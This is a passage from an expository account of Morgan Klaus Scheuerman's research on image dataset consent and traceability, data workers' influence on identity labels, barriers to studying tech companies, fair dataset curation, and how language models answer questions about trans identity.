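In the next dataset study, *From Human to Data to Dataset*, Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2023) asked whether people whose images end up in these collections could find out where their pictures had gone. The team, which included Denton and the Boulder researcher Casey Fiesler, called this "traceability", a term they took from food science, where it means being able to follow a product through the supply chain.

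The team expanded the earlier corpus to 2,227 datasets and selected 125 that contained images of people from websites, public places or public records. The sample included the ten most cited datasets, 22 from the 2021 study, five from a website that helps people find their photographs in datasets, and 88 chosen at random. Because it picked some datasets for being famous or controversial, the percentages do not describe all computer vision datasets.

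Of the 125 datasets, 101 included ordinary people, not just celebrities or public figures. The creators of only two mentioned consent, and one of those teams had asked the copyright holders, not the people pictured. Three teams offered to remove images on request, but only one extended the offer to people who appeared in them. The documentation for 24 datasets gave no source for at least some of the images, or nothing more specific than "the Internet".

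Anyone could download 75 of the datasets without signing an agreement, so there is no record of who has them. Creators who set conditions mostly protected themselves. Forty-eight datasets had terms forbidding commercial use and 16 had terms freeing the creators from legal liability, but only three had terms forbidding violations of ethics or privacy. The creators of one of those three had scraped trans people's YouTube videos, and they barred uses that would cause the people in the videos "humiliation, harassment, or mental anguish".

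Tracing a picture through datasets can be hard. If a wedding photographer uploads a picture of a guest to Flickr, researchers might copy it into YFCC100M, a large collection of Flickr images. A team at the University of Washington used YFCC100M to make MegaFace, a facial recognition dataset, and others used MegaFace to make DiveFace. To have the picture removed, the guest would have to find and contact each team. The photographer usually owns the copyright, so the guest could not use copyright law to object. Even if every team deleted the picture, a system trained on it might retain what it had learned.

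Withdrawing a dataset does not solve the problem either. Five of the 125 datasets had been withdrawn, including MegaFace in 2020, but DiveFace then relied on the same pictures in YFCC100M. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M in June 2019 after reports linked it to Chinese surveillance of Uyghurs. The number of papers citing it rose from 239 in 2019 to 394 in 2021. Some of these papers may only discuss or criticize the dataset, so the increase does not prove that more people used it. But copies remained available from third parties, and Microsoft used the dataset in an internal project after withdrawing it.

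Scheuerman and colleagues proposed that dataset creators get consent from the people pictured, blur those who have not agreed, publish a list of users, and announce and explain any withdrawal. They called some of these ideas idealistic. To notify the people in a crowd, creators would first have to identify them, which might itself require facial recognition. Blurring avoids this problem but makes the images useless for studying faces.

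Scheuerman's own 2019 test on Instagram photographs would not have met these standards, but his team destroyed the images, which prevented the repeated copying that makes other datasets hard to trace. The 2023 paper acknowledges that the benefits of some research may outweigh the harm of using public images, and recommends letting people opt out.

### AI ethics teaching and image tagging

DBLP also lists work on education and on measuring harm that Scheuerman contributed to. In *You Can't Sit With Us* (2021), Deborah Raji, Scheuerman and Razvan Amironesei, another member of the Genealogies of Data team, criticized AI ethics education as exclusionary. Denton and colleagues had raised a related concern in 2020, noting that machine learning textbooks and courses paid little or no attention to data.

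*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), which Scheuerman wrote with Microsoft researchers including Hanna Wallach and Solon Barocas, classifies the representational harms that image-tagging software can cause and examines how to measure them. These harms come from the way a system portrays people, as opposed to a direct loss such as a rejected job application. In 2015, for example, Google's photo software labeled Black people as "gorillas". A simple accuracy score would count that label as one error, the same as mistaking a cat for a dog.

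## From the dissertation to Sony AI, 2022 to 2026

### Doctorate and move to Sony AI

Scheuerman completed his doctorate in spring 2023 and stayed in Jed Brubaker's lab as a postdoctoral researcher until 2024, according to Brubaker's curriculum vitae. He then joined Sony AI. The April 2024 start date in The Org fits this timeline, although a paper he presented that June still listed him at Boulder. Wikipedia describes him as a visiting scholar at Boulder but cites no source.

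As a doctoral student, he told CU Boulder that he wanted to know "when and where decisions are made in the pipeline" that leads from a product idea to finished software. His four-page conference paper *Envisioning Identity* (2022) is about how the people who build software that interprets pictures of people decide what gender, race and other parts of identity mean. He called this subject "the social production of human-centric computer vision systems" in the subtitle.

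His earlier studies had examined finished products and published documents, which seldom showed why people had made particular decisions, so he had to talk to the people themselves. He studied the technology workers who plan and build products and the data workers who collect and label images for those products.

### How workers shape identity categories

The first study, *Products of Positionality* (Scheuerman and Brubaker, 2024), examined how technology workers shape the identity concepts in computer vision. Scheuerman had previously written about positionality mainly as something missing from dataset documentation, but this paper made it the main subject. It won a Best Paper Award at CHI.

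Suppose a team building a photo search tool is deciding whether to let customers filter people by gender. Someone who has often been taken for the wrong gender might object to a filter that the rest of the team regards as a convenience. If nobody on the team has had that experience, the team may release the filter without ever asking whether gender is visible in a photograph.

Scheuerman, Allison Woodruff and Brubaker studied the second group in *How Data Workers Shape Datasets* (2025). They interviewed data workers and observed them at work. Some were freelancers and others worked for outsourcing companies. Clients expect data workers to be fast and objective, but the researchers found that workers' perspectives on identity affected the images they collected and the labels they chose, which could introduce unintended social biases.

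Workers can differ in these ways without making mistakes. Suppose a client asks for photographs of women in "professional" clothing. One worker includes women in saris and another includes only women in suits. Both have followed the instructions, because the client never defined "professional", but software trained on the second collection may not recognize a sari as professional clothing. Quality checks often have several people label each image and keep the majority's answer. This catches careless errors, but if most of the workers share a background, it also removes the judgments of those who do not.

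An earlier study, *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), emphasized the client's role more. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two annotation companies and found that the priorities of clients and managers shaped the annotators' work. Clients and managers imposed the categories, which annotators mostly treated as a technical matter. If this is right, hiring a more varied group of annotators will change little, because none of them can change the categories.

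The two findings are compatible. A client can require every face to be labeled "male" or "female" and still leave the worker to decide which label suits a particular face. Researchers could measure how much the client's instructions and the worker's background each matter by giving the same instructions to workers from different backgrounds, then different instructions to similar workers, and comparing the labels. Interviews and observation can show how both influences operate, but not which is larger.

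The question now extends beyond images, because developers also pay annotators to judge AI systems' answers and use those judgments to train the systems to act in line with human values. Arzberger and colleagues (2026) argue that developers treat these annotators as interchangeable, even though a reader's experiences and culture affect whether a text seems fair.

### The difficulty of studying AI companies

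Scheuerman described the obstacles to this kind of research in *In the Walled Garden* (2024). He drew on five years of work, including three studies in which he spoke to 86 people in the industry and spent more than 400 hours on interviews and observation. He worked on some projects as an independent outsider and on others as a collaborator with a company's researchers or as a temporary contractor for the company.

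Scheuerman's first obstacle was finding participants. Colleagues posted his call for participants on Blind, an anonymous forum for verified tech employees, where it mostly drew criticism and suspicion. Introductions from people inside companies worked better, and having a company email address helped on one project. Even with contacts, recruiting for a single study took about a year. Many participants knew little about the history of their own company's computer vision products, so he needed to find several people who had worked on the same product.

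Many of those he found were afraid to talk. Technology companies commonly require employees to sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid them to reveal confidential information. One woman had left her company over ethical concerns but had never spoken about her time there. "The NDA is really the fear," she told Scheuerman. Some agreed to an interview and then withdrew because of a new controversy at their company. He also learned that employees had privately discussed whether to make him sign an NDA before speaking to him. Signing one would have made it hard for him to publish.

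Others distrusted academics. The head of data science at a company that makes AI for job interviews thought academics saw people in business as greedy and soulless. Scheuerman began telling potential participants upfront that he wanted to understand how they worked, not look for scandals. He also explained how he would keep them and their companies anonymous.

These assurances made people more willing to talk, but they limit what the research can reveal. If an engineer describes a careless decision about gender labels, readers cannot find out which product it affected or whether the company has since changed it. Scheuerman acknowledged this and thought it acceptable to keep the company secret so that he could publish what he learned. The method therefore works better for explaining how people in the industry make decisions than for holding a particular company responsible.

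Employees also had little to gain by taking part. Companies usually judge them by their contribution to products, and a user experience researcher told him that "the incentive structure is just to create products and ship it." Payment attracted lower-paid data workers, but it meant little to well-paid engineers, and some companies did not let them accept it. Scheuerman suggested giving an internal talk or writing a short report with participants, which their employers might count as an achievement. He noted that those who took part without such rewards probably already believed in sharing knowledge. His interviews may therefore overrepresent people who sympathize with academic research.

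### What companies would not allow

Company rules were the hardest obstacle. For one study, Scheuerman wanted to speak to people who labeled data under contract for a large technology company. His colleagues there asked its data teams and lawyers, who told them it was impossible. The workers' contracts prevented anyone from contacting them individually or collecting information about them, including their race and gender.

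The ban on collecting such information is a particular problem for research on positionality, because a company that knows nothing about its annotators cannot check whether people from different backgrounds label images differently. The ban may protect workers' privacy, but it also prevents the company from finding one possible source of bias in its products.

Scheuerman looked for substitutes by hiring freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and getting to know the head of a data production company through someone he had met at a workshop. The two groups in the 2025 study of data workers are also freelancers and company employees. Their experiences may resemble those of annotators at the largest technology companies, but this is difficult to check because the freelancers' NDAs prevented them from naming their clients.

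In another case, he and a company's research team planned to measure in a laboratory how content moderators, who review posts for rule violations, physically react to what they see. The company refused because it feared legal liability and damaging leaks at a time when journalists were reporting on moderators' wellbeing. It later approved a study using interviews, surveys and card sorting. These methods could record what moderators thought about harmful content, but not the physical reactions that the company had considered risky to document.

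Many companies also did not track how customers used their software, partly for privacy reasons. Employees who built a model often did not know how others were using it. Scheuerman had raised the same concern about Amazon in 2019.

Scheuerman recommended that companies let employees sign up to be contacted by researchers, agree on exceptions to NDAs before a project starts, and limit their reviews to protecting identities and trade secrets. He recognized that even these changes could let companies favor employees with flattering views. He did not expect companies to put research ahead of their own interests, and thought regulation was probably the most important step. He suggested, for example, expanding federal oversight of company research instead of leaving ethics reviews to the companies.

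The paper is one researcher's account of his own projects, so it cannot show how often companies turn researchers away. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem on a larger scale in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. They point out that technology companies control the data scientists need to study the effects of the companies' products, and that governments might use the results to regulate those companies.

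Scheuerman had probably already joined a technology company by the time *In the Walled Garden* appeared. An employee can talk to colleagues and see unreleased work without first spending a year on introductions. But Scheuerman had warned that full-time employees often need their company's approval to publish, and that outside readers find corporate research hard to judge because they cannot see the internal reviews. He had once studied how much importance people gave to identity characteristics in computer vision, but the company he did the study for had not given him permission to publish it.

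His warning applies to his own papers from Sony AI. Readers cannot know which studies a company has turned down, though the warning does not mean that the company has changed or suppressed any of his papers. The risk is probably greatest for research on Sony's own products and lower for research on practices across the field, the subject of his main dataset papers there.

### Dataset research at Sony AI

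For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (NeurIPS 2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 dataset curators and classified the challenges and trade-offs that curators face in trying to make datasets fair. The Google team had proposed interviews of this kind in 2020. Such interviews could help explain why someone who knows how to make a fairer dataset might still not do it.

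Cost can force a dataset curator to choose between aims. Suppose she has $60,000 and pays people $20 each for photographs they agree to share. She can include 3,000 people. She then finds that older people are missing and that recruiting them costs $60 each. If she spends half the money on them, she can include 500 older people and 1,500 others, which makes the dataset more varied but a third smaller. She could copy millions of pictures from the web for much less, but without consent. If she is advised to make datasets larger, more diverse and more respectful of consent, she still has to decide which aim to give up when she cannot afford all of them.

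The problem is greater for foundation models, large AI models trained on huge amounts of data and adapted to many uses. Scheuerman, Zhao and colleagues (2025) organized a CSCW workshop on the subject, *Responsibly Training Foundation Models*. They argued that researchers had made progress on ethical practices for smaller datasets, but that the scale of foundation models' training data created new difficulties. For instance, a curator can ask 3,000 paid participants for consent, but cannot realistically ask everyone who appears in billions of web pages. The organizers planned to work with attendees to identify such problems and develop a framework of possible solutions.

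Scheuerman also contributed to *TEDI* (2025), a paper on indicators for analyzing and comparing dataset documentation. His team had done similar work by hand in 2021. Standard indicators could make it easier to compare many datasets, but like the 2021 analysis, they would cover only what dataset creators chose to report.

### Language models and trans identity

Scheuerman continued to publish with his Boulder colleagues. In 2022 he and seven co-authors published a study of gender diverse people in online eating disorder communities, which received an honorable mention at CSCW, and in 2025 he, Katy Weathington and Brubaker published a study of how dating apps exclude queer people, according to Brubaker's curriculum vitae.

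He also began to study large language models, the software behind chatbots. In *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2025) asked two popular models questions about trans identity. They took the questions, all in English, from Quora, a public question-and-answer website. This gave them the wording of real people, including hostile ones, although people may ask a chatbot things they would not post publicly.

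The researchers judged the answers using their own knowledge of the trans community and examined how that knowledge influenced their judgments. They found that the models gave supportive answers even to highly transphobic questions, but some answers were themselves highly transphobic. According to Northeastern University (2026), the team asked hundreds of questions, and most answers were favorable to trans people but contained outdated ideas.

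This result shows why the researchers read the answers themselves. A chatbot's answer might, for example, urge people to respect a trans man while implying that he must have had surgery. A program that scores text as friendly or hostile would probably rate that answer as friendly, while someone familiar with trans people's lives would be more likely to notice the assumption.

The weakness of this method is that other readers, including other trans people, might judge the same answers differently. Disagreements among trans people about gender had come up in the 2018 interviews on safety. The findings are therefore informed judgments about what the models wrote, and they don't measure how trans people in general would react to it.

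Michael Ann DeVito, who co-wrote the study, told Northeastern University that language models are in a position to influence public opinion on trans issues. If so, outdated ideas in a friendly answer could do more harm than open hostility, because readers have less reason to question them. But the study examined only the models' answers, not their effect on readers. Companies have released newer models since the paper came out in October 2025, so its results do not show how current chatbots answer.

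Other researchers have developed tests that they can repeat on newer models. In *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, Ungless, Dev and colleagues used surveys and focus groups with trans and non-binary people to classify harmful answers, and suggested ways to check for each kind. This drew on more views than a research team can provide by itself.

*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2025) describes two tests for bias that may remain after developers have trained a model not to write offensive text. One measures whether a model links negative words with "transgender" more often than with "cisgender". In the other, the model acts as a medical scheduler and chooses whether a trans or a cisgender patient gets an appointment. The second test can detect bias that the Quora questions could not, because a model can answer questions about trans people politely and still favor cisgender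 patients when it schedules appointments.

### Views on AI and its risks

Scheuerman told CU Boulder in 2021 that he would like companies to "prioritize people over technological innovation". He used facial analysis himself to unlock his phone and tag people on social media, and he did not want to abolish it, but he asked whether companies should build some products at all. His 2024 recommendations were more specific about who should act, because he had come to think that companies would not open themselves to outside research unless the law required it.

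In 2021 he spoke about facial analysis misidentifying people and enabling discrimination, and in 2024 he wrote mainly about corporate secrecy. He did not mention catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of advanced AI, either time, but that does not show what he thinks about them.
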